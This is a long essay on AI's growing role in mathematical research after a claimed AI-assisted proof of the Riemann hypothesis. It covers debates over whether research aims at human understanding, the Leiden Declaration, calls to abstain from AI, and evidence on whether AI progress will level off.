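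Venkatesh gives an example of how well abstraction can work. Mathematicians often treat functions as points in a space with infinitely many dimensions. If two functions are 2 apart and a third is at most 1 away from each, you can see at once that the third must be exactly halfway between them. Without this picture, you would have to work through a page of integrals. The picture helps because people already have intuitions about space, but a machine's most efficient ideas may not resemble anything people have experienced.

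The Riemann proof suggests that a shorter proof can be harder to read. According to Rubinstein, Sernau's team posted a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. An AI that compressed its results for its own use might therefore leave out what people need, so somebody would have to ask for legible versions and pay for the extra work. The two editions also support Barak, because they show that people can get a readable version if they want one.

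The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Barak. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that anyone can explain. His argument draws on the fact that any general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can run any program that another one can. Deutsch thinks something similar holds for minds. In his view, a faster thinker with more memory could reach an explanation sooner, but people could eventually understand it too. They can also use technology to extend their own speed and memory.

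Even if Deutsch is right, people might not be able to keep pace with AI. Someone who read 20 pages of Alpöge's 60,000-page version every day would need more than eight years to finish, and AI could produce many more proofs in the meantime. Better explanations would shorten the reading, but people could keep up only if those explanations arrived as fast as new results.

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks there are things people can never understand. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. A rat can't understand some things that a monkey can, and a monkey has no concept of an electron. McGinn sees no reason to think that human minds are free of such limits, and argues that the link between the brain and consciousness may be beyond us. Hadari and Koberda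 allow for the same possibility in mathematics, since their model includes ways of organizing ideas that a community can't reach even with unlimited time.

Deutsch could reply that rats and monkeys are not universal explainers, so their limits are little evidence of ours. This reply depends on whether understanding an idea is just carrying out the right computation. The one-rule proof shows that running a program step by step is not enough, because you can follow every line without understanding the idea. Deutsch would say that you then lack an explanation, and that people could create one. McGinn could answer that some theories have no explanation that would fit into a human mind. The progress on the Riemann proof is weak evidence for Deutsch, because people built that proof's ingredients and so already have many of the concepts. A theory that machines had developed over many generations,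 with little human input, would be a much better test.

In his story *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, published in Nature in 2000, Ted Chiang imagined what would happen if people fell behind. The story takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal. Its advanced researchers are "metahumans" with enhanced intelligence, rather than machines, and they exchange findings in a form that ordinary people can't follow. Ordinary scientists have submitted no original research to the journal for 25 years. Some left science, and others now interpret metahuman publications or take metahuman inventions apart to learn how they work. The editorial defends this work, partly because ordinary scientists might find uses that metahumans have overlooked.

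People now reading Claude's code to find out why the Riemann hypothesis is true are doing something similar, although they can question the machine and ask it for a clearer version. In Chiang's story, metahuman science doesn't wait for its interpreters, and machine research wouldn't have to either, unless people required it to. A medical regulator, for instance, could refuse to approve a drug until somebody understood how it worked, but regulators have approved many drugs without that knowledge when trials showed they were safe and effective.

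## If the aim of research is that people understand

AI could still prove theorems and find effective drugs without waiting for people to understand its research. But many mathematicians say they do research so that people will understand mathematics, and by that standard a theorem nobody understands is unfinished work. If they are right, no improvement in AI can make people unnecessary to mathematics.

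### Thurston's question

People who hold this view usually cite William Thurston, whose early theorems had unintentionally led other mathematicians to leave the field of foliations. In his essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, written in 1993, Thurston objects to asking how mathematicians prove theorems, because this assumes that progress consists of theorems. He would rather ask how they "advance human understanding of mathematics".

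Thurston took part of his evidence from computing. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computation to prove that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Thurston thought their proof was controversial because mathematicians wanted to understand why four colors are enough and couldn't learn that from the computation. He thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was right. Similarly, people new to computers may print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list.

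Thurston also points out that people understand the same thing in different ways. The derivative, for example, measures how fast a quantity changes. For y = x² at x = 3, it is 6. You can think of it as a speed, as the slope of the line that touches the curve at that point, or as what you would see if you looked at the curve through a microscope. Between x = 3 and x = 3.001, y rises from 9 to 9.006001, so up close the curve looks like a straight line that rises 6 for every 1 across. These differences start to disappear once you write a formal definition. A library of formal proofs could therefore hold every theorem about derivatives and still lack most of what Thurston meant by understanding.

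Applied to AI, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The aim of mathematical research is that people understand mathematics.
2. Nobody, human or machine, can understand something on another person's behalf.
3. So research achieves its aim only if people understand the results.
4. So mathematical research will always need people.

The claim that understanding can't be delegated is hard to dispute. The claim that research aims at people's understanding is much easier to dispute, and so is the last step, because "people" might mean students and readers, while the conclusion seems to be that researchers will still have work.

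Thurston doesn't really defend the claim that the aim of research is human understanding. He tentatively defines mathematicians as "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics", and admits that this may sound almost circular. Under that definition, a machine couldn't be a mathematician whatever it did, but this doesn't help us decide whether to use machines for mathematical research.

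The essay was also part of a dispute with Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticized speculative mathematics and used Thurston's work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote the essay often forget this dispute. Jaffe and Quinn replied in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician as powerful as Thurston should be careful about assuming that others need only what he needs.

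Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers, rejects the premise that research aims at human understanding. In *Opinion 182* (2022), he writes that the goal of mathematics is knowledge, and that people will very soon understand only its most trivial parts. He predicts that anyone who still does pure mathematics by hand will then count as an eccentric hobbyist. The computer scientist Oded Goldreich argues more moderately, in *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians*, that being convinced of a claim differs from understanding it, and that most mathematicians use many results in their research that they don't really understand.

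Goldreich's observation suggests a more plausible premise, that mathematicians don't need to understand every result but want somebody to understand the important ones. That requires far less human work than understanding everything AI produces.

### What a correct proof leaves out

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) give a recent version of the argument in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, starting from what proofs are good for. They call a proof correct if somebody could translate it into a formal proof, and say it has epistemic value if it does what mathematicians want proofs to do. They argue that a proof can have either property without the other.

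Lean would certify a proof that 317 + 458 = 775, but no mathematician would learn anything from it. Mathematicians did learn from Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color theorem, even though it was wrong. It took eleven years for anyone to notice the error, but Appel and Haken's later proof still relied on Kempe's trick of swapping two colors along a chain of regions.

Weatherall and Wolfson offer an explanation of why correctness and value usually go together. Logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already considered good. So formalizing an argument shows that it resembles good arguments, but doesn't make it good. They conclude that producing correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. An AI's proof has to give mathematicians something more, such as a method they can reuse.

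Weatherall and Wolfson's conclusion seems right for proofs in general, but sometimes knowing that a result is true is nearly enough. Andrew Sutherland could use the Riemann hypothesis even when hardly anyone understood its proof, and many people just wanted to know whether it was true. The conclusion matters more for the thousands of theorems that nobody was waiting to see settled.

They also discuss a thought experiment that the philosopher Yehuda Rav published in 1999, in which an oracle tells you whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought the oracle would end mathematics, because people invent methods and concepts while searching for proofs and would no longer have a reason to search. Rav's oracle answers only yes or no, whereas Claude and ChatGPT also supply proofs, and people can ask them to explain each step. His argument therefore applies less strongly to them, unless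 people learn something by searching that they can't learn from an explanation.

### Four kinds of mathematical work

Hadari and Koberda divide mathematical inquiry into knowledge, understanding, making sense and figuring out. The table applies their division to Euler's formula.

| Kind of work | What it involves | In the case of Euler's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Results and the arguments for them | V − E + F = 2, with a proof |
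| Understanding | Grasping how the ideas depend on one another | Seeing why the dikes left standing must form a tree |
| Making sense | Fitting results into the wider subject, and changing the subject to fit them | Turning a fact about solids into a fact about surfaces |
| Figuring out | Finding the words and concepts that make a problem approachable | Deciding to count corners, edges and faces |

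Hadari and Koberda connect this to Philip Kitcher's account, in which mathematics has five parts: its language, the statements mathematicians accept, the reasoning they accept, the questions they consider important, and their standards. When the Riemann proof passed its checks, only the accepted statements changed. Understanding the proof would mean seeing how its reasoning and concepts fit together, while making sense of it could change the language, questions, and standards. Their example of such a change is the discovery of hyperbolic geometry, in which a line has many parallels through the same point. Mathematicians had to revise what they meant by geometry.

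Hadari and Koberda describe how a journal asked one of them in September for a quick opinion on a paper by a prominent mathematician. As he read, he began to suspect that AI had written all of it. A note at the end acknowledged some help from AI. He didn't object to that and had no particular doubts about the mathematics, but the paper still unsettled him. To explain why, they imagine two identical papers, one by a person and one by a machine. Both contain the same knowledge, but readers can no longer assume that whoever wrote a paper had to understand the subject to write it.

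Hadari and Koberda leave open that AI could also do these four kinds of work. They write that the production of knowledge, "and perhaps even understanding", need no longer be exclusively human. They also propose setting up separate communities of AI agents with different abilities and standards, to see which mathematical concepts each would invent. If all the communities came up with prime numbers, for instance, that would be some evidence that primes aren't just a human preference.

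They argue for "intergenerational epistemic stewardship", meaning that each generation should keep mathematical traditions going, along with the chance to take part in them, even if progress no longer depends on people. Their case for human mathematicians therefore doesn't weaken as AI improves, but it does depend on a duty to later generations. Someone who doesn't accept that duty has no reason to accept the conclusion.

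### Uses that don't require understanding

*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) lists four functions of mathematics: discovering fundamental truths, serving as part of human culture, providing tools for applications, and developing people's minds. The argument from understanding works well for culture and the development of minds, because both have to take place in people. It works badly for tools, because an engineer who needs a theorem to design an antenna needs it to be true regardless of who understands it.

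The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes this point on the blog Windows on Theory. Archimedes, Newton, Euler, Gauss and von Neumann were all deeply interested in applications, so it would be odd to say that applications had never been part of the aim. But Barak would keep people in pure research too. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, and both now have many, including codes and satellite navigation. Barak argues that because such uses can take decades to appear, we couldn't soon tell whether a community of machines was producing research as valuable as the human kind. This is a good reason not to dismiss human mathematicians quickly, but it concerns only the value of what research produces, so a long enough record of useful machine research would remove it.

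The most thorough dismissal is Borretti's *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, written the day after OpenAI announced its ten results in August. Borretti argues that machines will have better taste than the people who hope to direct them, and will be better at choosing which results belong in the larger structure of mathematics. People who hope to study what the machines find will, in Borretti's view, eventually be unable to reach the frontier in a lifetime.

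Borretti says that mathematicians have misjudged who their audience is. He predicts that AIs will use new mathematics to do science, and other AIs will use that science to do engineering. Companies that pay people to understand each step, he says, will lose to companies that don't.

The competition argument is strong for companies, at least where the law doesn't require a person to understand the product. It doesn't apply in the same way to people who study prime numbers out of curiosity, since nobody can outcompete them at satisfying it. Chess players have kept playing for this reason. Borretti replies that chess is self-contained, whereas mathematics is useful to all of science, so there is large demand for machines that replace mathematicians. This demand explains why somebody will build the machines, but not why amateurs would stop doing mathematics.

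Borretti's better reply is that few people can keep up an activity for long when nobody else cares about it. Borretti still writes programs by hand for pleasure, but finds that AI has made the programming community worse. People who used to discuss the design of programming languages now discuss how to manage agents, and anyone who posts a handmade project gets careless machine-written contributions. If the same happened in mathematics, people would still be free to understand it, but fewer would make the effort.

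### Learners, teachers and discoverers

Understanding requires a learner and usually a teacher. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Gowers imagines a future in which AI has solved a great many problems, formal proofs leave no doubt about the solutions, and a language model will explain any of them in as much detail as you like. Gowers also asks why a later version of ChatGPT couldn't chat with you about your background and tastes and then write the ideal textbook for you.

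In August 2026, models did not yet explain mathematics well enough. In The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, Melanie Matchett Wood says the best models explain the easy parts of an argument at length and rush through the hard ones. But models have been improving quickly. If they learn to explain the hard parts well, Thurston's aim could be met better than ever, with people learning more mathematics than they do now, from machines instead of human teachers.

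Gowers thinks something would still be missing, because mathematicians enjoy discussing mathematics with one another and couldn't if everyone had read a different book. An AI could deliberately teach many people the same things, but Gowers notes that a system able to arrange people's interests like this would be a safety problem.

Students understand Euler's formula without having discovered it, and most of what any mathematician knows is other people's work. So the argument from understanding doesn't show that we need human discoverers, unless people have to make discoveries to understand well. *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, an essay against using AI to prove theorems, argues that they do, since we understand mathematics better when we do it ourselves, and mathematicians often study other people's proofs because they hope to write something original.

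Some of this is clearly true, which is why textbooks contain exercises. But an exercise works even though thousands of people have already solved it. A student who didn't look up the answer could learn as much from struggling with a problem that an AI solved last year as from struggling with an open one. Research training might therefore survive as a long series of very hard exercises. The same essay identifies motivation as the weak point of this idea. People want to believe that they are adding something, and many would not spend their lives on solved problems.

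A case from August shows what people can add to an AI's proof. OpenAI's example of a non-sofic group filled the gap between two papers that Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom had published in 2016 and 2019. The pair quickly wrote a sequel that simplified the result and built on it. Thom told The Washington Post that the new concepts had come from people engaging with the proof, and that it was "not yet the AI that does it". Kun and Thom were discovering something as well as learning it, so discovery and learning are hard to separate at present. But Thom did say "yet", and another AI might have written the sequel.

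### Who would pay

Even if people accept that understanding is the aim, they might not pay anyone to pursue it. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia, recalls in Boston Review that Pierre Deligne chose mathematical research when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing". Such jobs are fairly recent. Barak points out that Galileo depended on the Medici family, Fermat was a lawyer, and Newton worked at the Royal Mint. States began to pay for pure research only from the seventeenth century.

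Etingof and Gerovitch give several reasons to expect that jobs for mathematicians will continue. Donors have endowed many posts, and universities generally can't spend that money on anything else. People with mathematics doctorates have found work easily outside universities. Students also kept attending lectures in person when excellent free ones were online, which suggests that they want more from a teacher than information. These are good reasons to expect a slow decline rather than a sudden one. They are less convincing over several decades, because AI tutors, unlike online lectures, can answer a student's questions.

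*The AI dissenter viewpoint* argues that taxpayers never cared much about new theorems. They pay for mathematicians who teach calculus to engineers, train graduate students and explain the subject to the public, and replacing them with cheaper theorem-provers would lose that work. This is probably the best financial case for keeping mathematicians. But it only justifies paying them to teach, so a university that accepted it could cut their research time.

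Universities would also have to change what they reward. Etingof and Gerovitch want hiring committees to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination, since a paper is no longer good evidence that its author understands it. Gowers imagines that one person gets a model to solve an important problem with a single prompt, and another digests the solution and explains it to everyone else. He would give most of the credit to the second person, out of gratitude for a service, much as we feel grateful to the author of a beautiful textbook.

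### How expertise could be lost

In one of two very different futures that Daniel Litt has described, mathematicians have a library that holds every proof, and they still have mathematics to do. They would have to decide what they wanted to know, find it among endless proofs like the one about 317 + 458, and then understand it. An AI librarian could help with the first two tasks, but people would have to do the understanding themselves.

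Litt described the other future in a talk called "The End of Mathematics", at a meeting of about 40 people at OpenAI's offices in early August. In that future, AI produces so much advanced research that there is little incentive to keep human experts. According to The Washington Post, Litt sees a chance of a world with no high-quality mathematical research, in which human expertise is "totally lost". He considers this unlikely, but thinks mathematicians have to act to prevent it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who helped organize the meeting, mentioned milder possibilities, including one in which mathematicians become something like museum curators, who choose from what AI has found.

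Both of Litt's futures might contain the same proofs, but they differ in whether enough people still want to read them. Gowers argues that this could matter more than the proofs. If a pandemic killed every mathematician and nobody else, the books and papers would survive, but nobody would know how to use them, and reviving the subject would take decades. Gowers fears that AI could have the same effect in a decade or two if people no longer saw a reason to spend years becoming experts.

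This could happen gradually. Suppose a subject has 40 experts with 40-year careers, so that one retires and one starts each year. If new students stop coming, half the experts will still be there after 20 years, and the subject may look healthy, especially if AI is publishing more theorems in it than ever. But if it takes an expert ten years to train a successor, training has to start within 30 years, while the youngest expert still has ten years left. In practice the deadline would probably come sooner, because experts with few colleagues and no students tend to leave the subject, as they did with foliations.

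The better AI can explain things, the less permanent the loss would be. After Gowers's pandemic, people would have only the literature. If they also had an AI that could teach as well as the best mathematicians, a few determined students could revive a dead subject much faster. So the ability that would put human teachers out of work would also make it easier to recover from losing them. But AI couldn't make people want to learn, and they might not know that there was anything worth recovering.

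### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have begun to organize a response. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), written by a working group of 16 that included Harris, appeared on June 2, after a conference of about 60 people in the Netherlands the previous September. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 3,000 people had signed it by late August. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding.

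The declaration lists five values: proofs that give both certainty and understanding, authors who take credit and responsibility, arguments that anyone can check without proprietary tools, fair evaluation, and a community with the expertise and freedom to choose its own direction. It warns that AI threatens each of them, and that broader understanding of the field "may be permanently lost". It asks mathematicians to disclose how they used AI, credit the people whose ideas it drew on, and consider which companies' tools they are willing to use, but it doesn't ask them to give up AI. It also calls for public research laboratories independent of the industry.

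Gowers attended the conference but didn't sign the declaration, less because he disagreed with anything concrete in it than because some of its claims seemed too confident to him. He shares the concern about expertise, but isn't sure mathematicians should try to keep the custom of attaching theorems to authors. If AI solves problems by itself, there may be nobody to credit, and people might come to accept this as they accept that astronomers don't own stars. The declaration says credit belongs to people, but Gowers doesn't think any person should get credit for the solution to the unit distance problem.

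Gowers is also wary of defending the old way of working on the grounds that it was enjoyable. He would be sad to lose the pleasure of struggling with a problem for months, but points out that only a tiny fraction of the world's population has ever had it. It would be hard to tell everyone else to wait longer for results so that mathematicians can keep that pleasure. This objection doesn't weaken the argument from understanding, because people can still come to understand a result that was easy to reach.

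Harris's reply, *mathematics is not rational really*, grants that Gowers describes a future in which mathematics doesn't need mathematicians because he thinks it likely, not because it makes him happy. But Harris calls that vision, which people in the technology industry often share, "a political intervention". The warning is fair, since people who believe a change is inevitable have less reason to resist it. It doesn't show that the prediction is wrong, though, and Gowers made the prediction in a post about how to keep mathematical culture alive.

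### Mathematics without AI

Some mathematicians go further and want to do mathematics without AI. Max Weinreich has called for "total opposition to artificial mathematics". He wants departments to set rules against AI in students' work, reserve some jobs for mathematicians who avoid it, and give AI-free papers more weight in promotions. *The AI dissenter viewpoint* supports these proposals and adds a moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems. Besides the argument about understanding, it says that AI companies have profited from mathematicians' work while endangering their jobs, and that it is wrong to help these companies build machines that surpass people at everything.

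The essay says the strongest argument against a ban is that it could greatly reduce human understanding, because AI can answer questions that people badly want answered. It concedes that progress would be slower without AI, and relies instead on the ethical objections to AI. It also concedes that people could cheat, that those who obeyed would fall behind, and that a worldwide ban is unlikely to succeed.

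Barak asks whether an AI-free paper could cite a theorem that AI had proved. If so, its author would still depend on AI, and if not, the author would have to avoid everything that relied on the Riemann proof. Hadari and Koberda wonder whether anyone can still be wholly free of AI's influence, and whether "AI-vegan" papers, as some mathematicians call them, are a good use of resources when AI can help people understand more. Etingof and Gerovitch respect the choice to abstain, but write that "there is no button to opt out". In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) urges colleagues to keep up with the technology so they can respond to it properly.

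A moratorium among mathematicians would also do little to stop AI companies from producing large numbers of theorems, because the companies can do so without outside help. OpenAI chose the problems for its October release and ran the models itself. If mathematicians had refused to engage with the results, the papers would still exist, but fewer people would understand them. Refusing to help companies train and test their models might have more effect, but companies can also hire mathematicians, as OpenAI hired Tsimerman.

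The case for abstaining is stronger when the aim is to train people. A student who asks ChatGPT for every proof may never learn to find one, so a department can sensibly forbid AI in some courses and encourage it in others. Chess players already prepare with engines but have to play their games without them. Research is harder to protect in this way. Two chess players can agree not to use engines, and nobody else can finish their game for them. But after a mathematician has spent five years on a problem without AI, someone who never agreed to abstain can solve it overnight.

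## Whether progress is likely to level off

If AI stopped improving soon, things would be much easier for mathematicians who want to avoid it and for those who expect to keep choosing the questions. Nobody can say with confidence whether it will. But some older forecasts can now be checked against what happened, and in November and December 2026 AI companies published better data on how fast their models are improving.

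### Forecasts and what happened

In his 2000 essay *Rough Structure and Classification*, Gowers expected people to stop doing research mathematics within about a century. He thought mathematicians' last job would be to operate theorem-proving machines and find uses for them. AI researchers expected only somewhat faster progress. In a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the typical respondent thought machines would have an even chance of routinely proving theorems fit for top journals by around 2059. That task included coming up with the theorems, so it covered some question-asking as well as proof.

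In March 2025, Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that AI would not be writing first-rate mathematics papers by itself by March 2030. Under the terms in Besiroglu (2025), *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, AI would have to produce number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. It would get no detailed guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt would be the judge. In an interview with Epoch AI, Litt added that the AI would have to do this repeatedly, so a single odd counterexample to a big conjecture wouldn't count.

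Litt gave 3:1 odds, so he stood to lose three times as much as he could win, and would break even on average if his chance of losing were 25%. By February 2026 he had changed his mind, writing "I now expect to lose this bet" in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*. A prediction market on the question stood at 63% that April, before any of the famous results. The cost limit is unlikely to prevent him from losing, since OpenAI said the tokens behind its August results cost roughly $2,000.

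In the same interview, Litt predicted that AI would solve none of the Millennium problems autonomously in the next ten years, and gave the Riemann hypothesis about a 15% chance of being proved by anyone in that time. By the end of November 2026, AI had produced a Navier–Stokes proof and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Litt could defend the first prediction on narrow grounds, because the Navier–Stokes proof may depend on a loophole and Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann proof also doesn't show that his 15% estimate was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. But he was wrong to reason that the tasks AI could soon help with were not what held up major conjectures.

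Other experts were surprised too. One of OpenAI's August results settled how fast a certain Ramsey number grows, a question Gowers had not necessarily expected to see answered in his lifetime. The Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg writes in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that she did not predict that AI would solve major problems and did not believe it had until she saw it herself at the end of July.

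Some forecasts predicted progress sooner than it came. In March 2023, Olle Häggström suggested that AI might be able to write a passable doctoral dissertation in mathematics within a couple of years. He recounts in *A paradigm shift in mathematics* that a computer scientist in the audience took this to mean by March 2, 2025, and no AI had done it by then. Fourteen months after that date, GPT-5.5 Pro took under two hours to produce what Gowers considered a perfectly reasonable chapter of a combinatorics dissertation, though it relied heavily on a student's ideas.

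Most of these forecasts expected progress to take longer than it did, and the one that expected it too early was off by little more than a year. This is a reason to doubt confident claims that AI is about to level off. It is weaker evidence about theory-building, because people can be wrong about how soon machines will prove theorems and still be right that new theories are harder.

### Proving and asking in current forecasts

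Recent forecasts are easy to misread because some, such as Jacob Tsimerman's two-year forecast, cover only proofs. Outside mathematics, Thomas Kwa built a simple model of when AI will automate AI research, published in METR's *Notes*. If AI did 99% of that work, people could hardly still be choosing most of the questions.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Does it cover question-asking? |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated in about 2032 | Mostly |
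| Gowers, May 2026 | AI will soon build theories and ask interesting questions at a high level | Yes |
| Häggström, May 2026 | Within 6 to 12 months, any doctoral student in mathematics could produce a good thesis in a week | Not necessarily, since the student can choose the topic |
| Barreto, July 2026 | In about two years, language models will produce theory as important as the best recent work by people | Yes |
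| Tsimerman, 2026 | A two-year forecast for proof | No |

Nobody in the table expects a plateau before machines are good at proofs, and most expect machines to go further. But these are people who chose to make predictions about AI, and someone who expects little change has less reason to publish a date.

### A test with no room left

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated.

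A saturated test can't show whether models are still improving. Suppose you measure progress by the odds of solving a problem, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A tenfold improvement in the odds raises a score of 30% to 81%, but it raises a score of 97.6% only to 99.8%. A plot of the scores would therefore flatten even if the models were improving as fast as ever.

We also learned little about question-asking from the test. Before the tier was saturated, Litt's interviewer at Epoch extrapolated the trend and suggested that it probably would be by the end of the following year. Litt replied that saturating it wasn't relevant to what he wanted from AI, which was to look for strange and interesting new examples.

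### OpenAI's loss data

Developers can get round the ceiling by measuring how well a model predicts text. In *pretraining*, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You show the model the first three words and note the probability it gives to "chocolate". You do the same for every token in a text and calculate

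loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its loss is 0.34. Perfect prediction would mean a loss of 0, but no model can get there on ordinary text, because people don't write predictably.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The loss measures how badly each model predicted the same sample of OpenAI's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. A token that a model typically gave a probability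 of 0.50 would get 0.51 a year later at the old pace and 0.58 at the new one.

One part of AI development can stall for years while AI as a whole keeps improving. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. During those years, OpenAI's models went from struggling with school mathematics to solving Erdős problems. The gains came from what developers do after pretraining, mainly reinforcement learning. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

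The recent drop may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the drop reflects a one-time catch-up. The data are also thin. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve could be an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the sample of code was small.

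### Is progress in capabilities speeding up?

Broader measures show a steadier rise. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has gone up by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Unlike OpenAI's loss data, the index did not bend upwards in early 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that this difference arises because models vary in how well they use a long answer. A model that predicts text better may not be equally good at using another hour of reasoning.

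The earlier acceleration may have been a series of one-time speedups. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The second change worried people because they thought AI was speeding up its own development. But if each company doubled its pace just once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, the speedups are not compounding.

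Google DeepMind's account fits this reading, at least up to October. Decrypt writes that the company reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organizational investment. Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind later called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless things changed quickly or the statements refer to different gains.

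None of these measures shows progress levelling off, but they can't rule out that it will do so soon. Suppose two abilities start at 1, and one doubles every year without limit while the other grows almost as fast at first but can never exceed 100. Their early measurements would be hard to tell apart.

| Years | No limit | Limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 |
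| 7 | 128 | 56 |

With noisy data, three years of growth that will continue can look the same as three years of growth that will level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) discuss a well-known trend of this kind, METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can do had doubled every seven months since 2019. To judge whether such a trend will level off, you need to know what is driving it and whether that could run out. *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs* reports that Adam Brown of Google DeepMind expects progress to continue because companies will have more computing power and more smart people, and because there are still easy ways to improve AI's reasoning.

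### Computing power, money and energy

More computing brings smaller and smaller improvements in loss. Researchers usually describe this with a formula like

L = E + A / C^α,

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computing, E is the part that no model can remove, and A and α are constants. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computing removes only about 11% of the avoidable loss, and halving it takes about a million times as much. Companies have therefore had to increase computing enormously just to keep going.

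In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* estimated that AI chips took up about 15% of the capacity of the factories that can make them. That share can double to 30% and then 60%, but not again, so further growth then depends on new factories. Redwood expected growth in computing to slow by around 2029, and AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years later. New power plants and grid connections also take years to build.

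Money could run short first. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), and they spent about $410 billion in 2025. If spending kept growing at that rate, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029. Investors might pay that if AI earned enough, but they would have to commit the money before knowing whether it would.

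A limit on computing would slow progress but not stop it, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same computers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. The later models needed about 44 times less computing to do equally well on a set of fairly easy tests, so the computing needed fell by almost half each year. However, researchers need computers to find such improvements, and economists disagree about how much progress they could make with fewer.

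### Too little human text

Most of that gain came from better data. Patel and Han found that better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. In 2019 the best public collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, collections covered far more of the internet, and trained programs picked out the most useful pages.

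This suggests one way progress could stall. People aren't writing another internet's worth of text, and sorting the same pages more carefully can only help so much. Developers also train models on text written by other models. Patel and Han did not test how well this works, though they say they have no particular reason to think it fails. They also doubt that careful selection matters as much for the largest models, which have room for plenty of mediocre text.

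OpenAI's figures are some evidence against a shortage of human writing, because the loss fell fastest in 2026, when a shortage should have been getting worse. But the company measured the loss on code, and AI can produce new code and test whether it works, as it can with formal proofs. A shortage would do more damage in subjects where a model's writing is hard to check, such as history or much of medicine.

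### Slowing down on purpose

People could also decide to halt progress, which, unlike the other causes of a plateau, would let them choose its level. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures partly to propose that companies agree on shared limits. Each company would promise not to train a model below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's falling curve, but he pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. If the companies had agreed in 2023 to stay at about GPT-4's loss, they could still have made most of the progress that led to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Lorica adds that Anthropic also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement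 learning, and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train.

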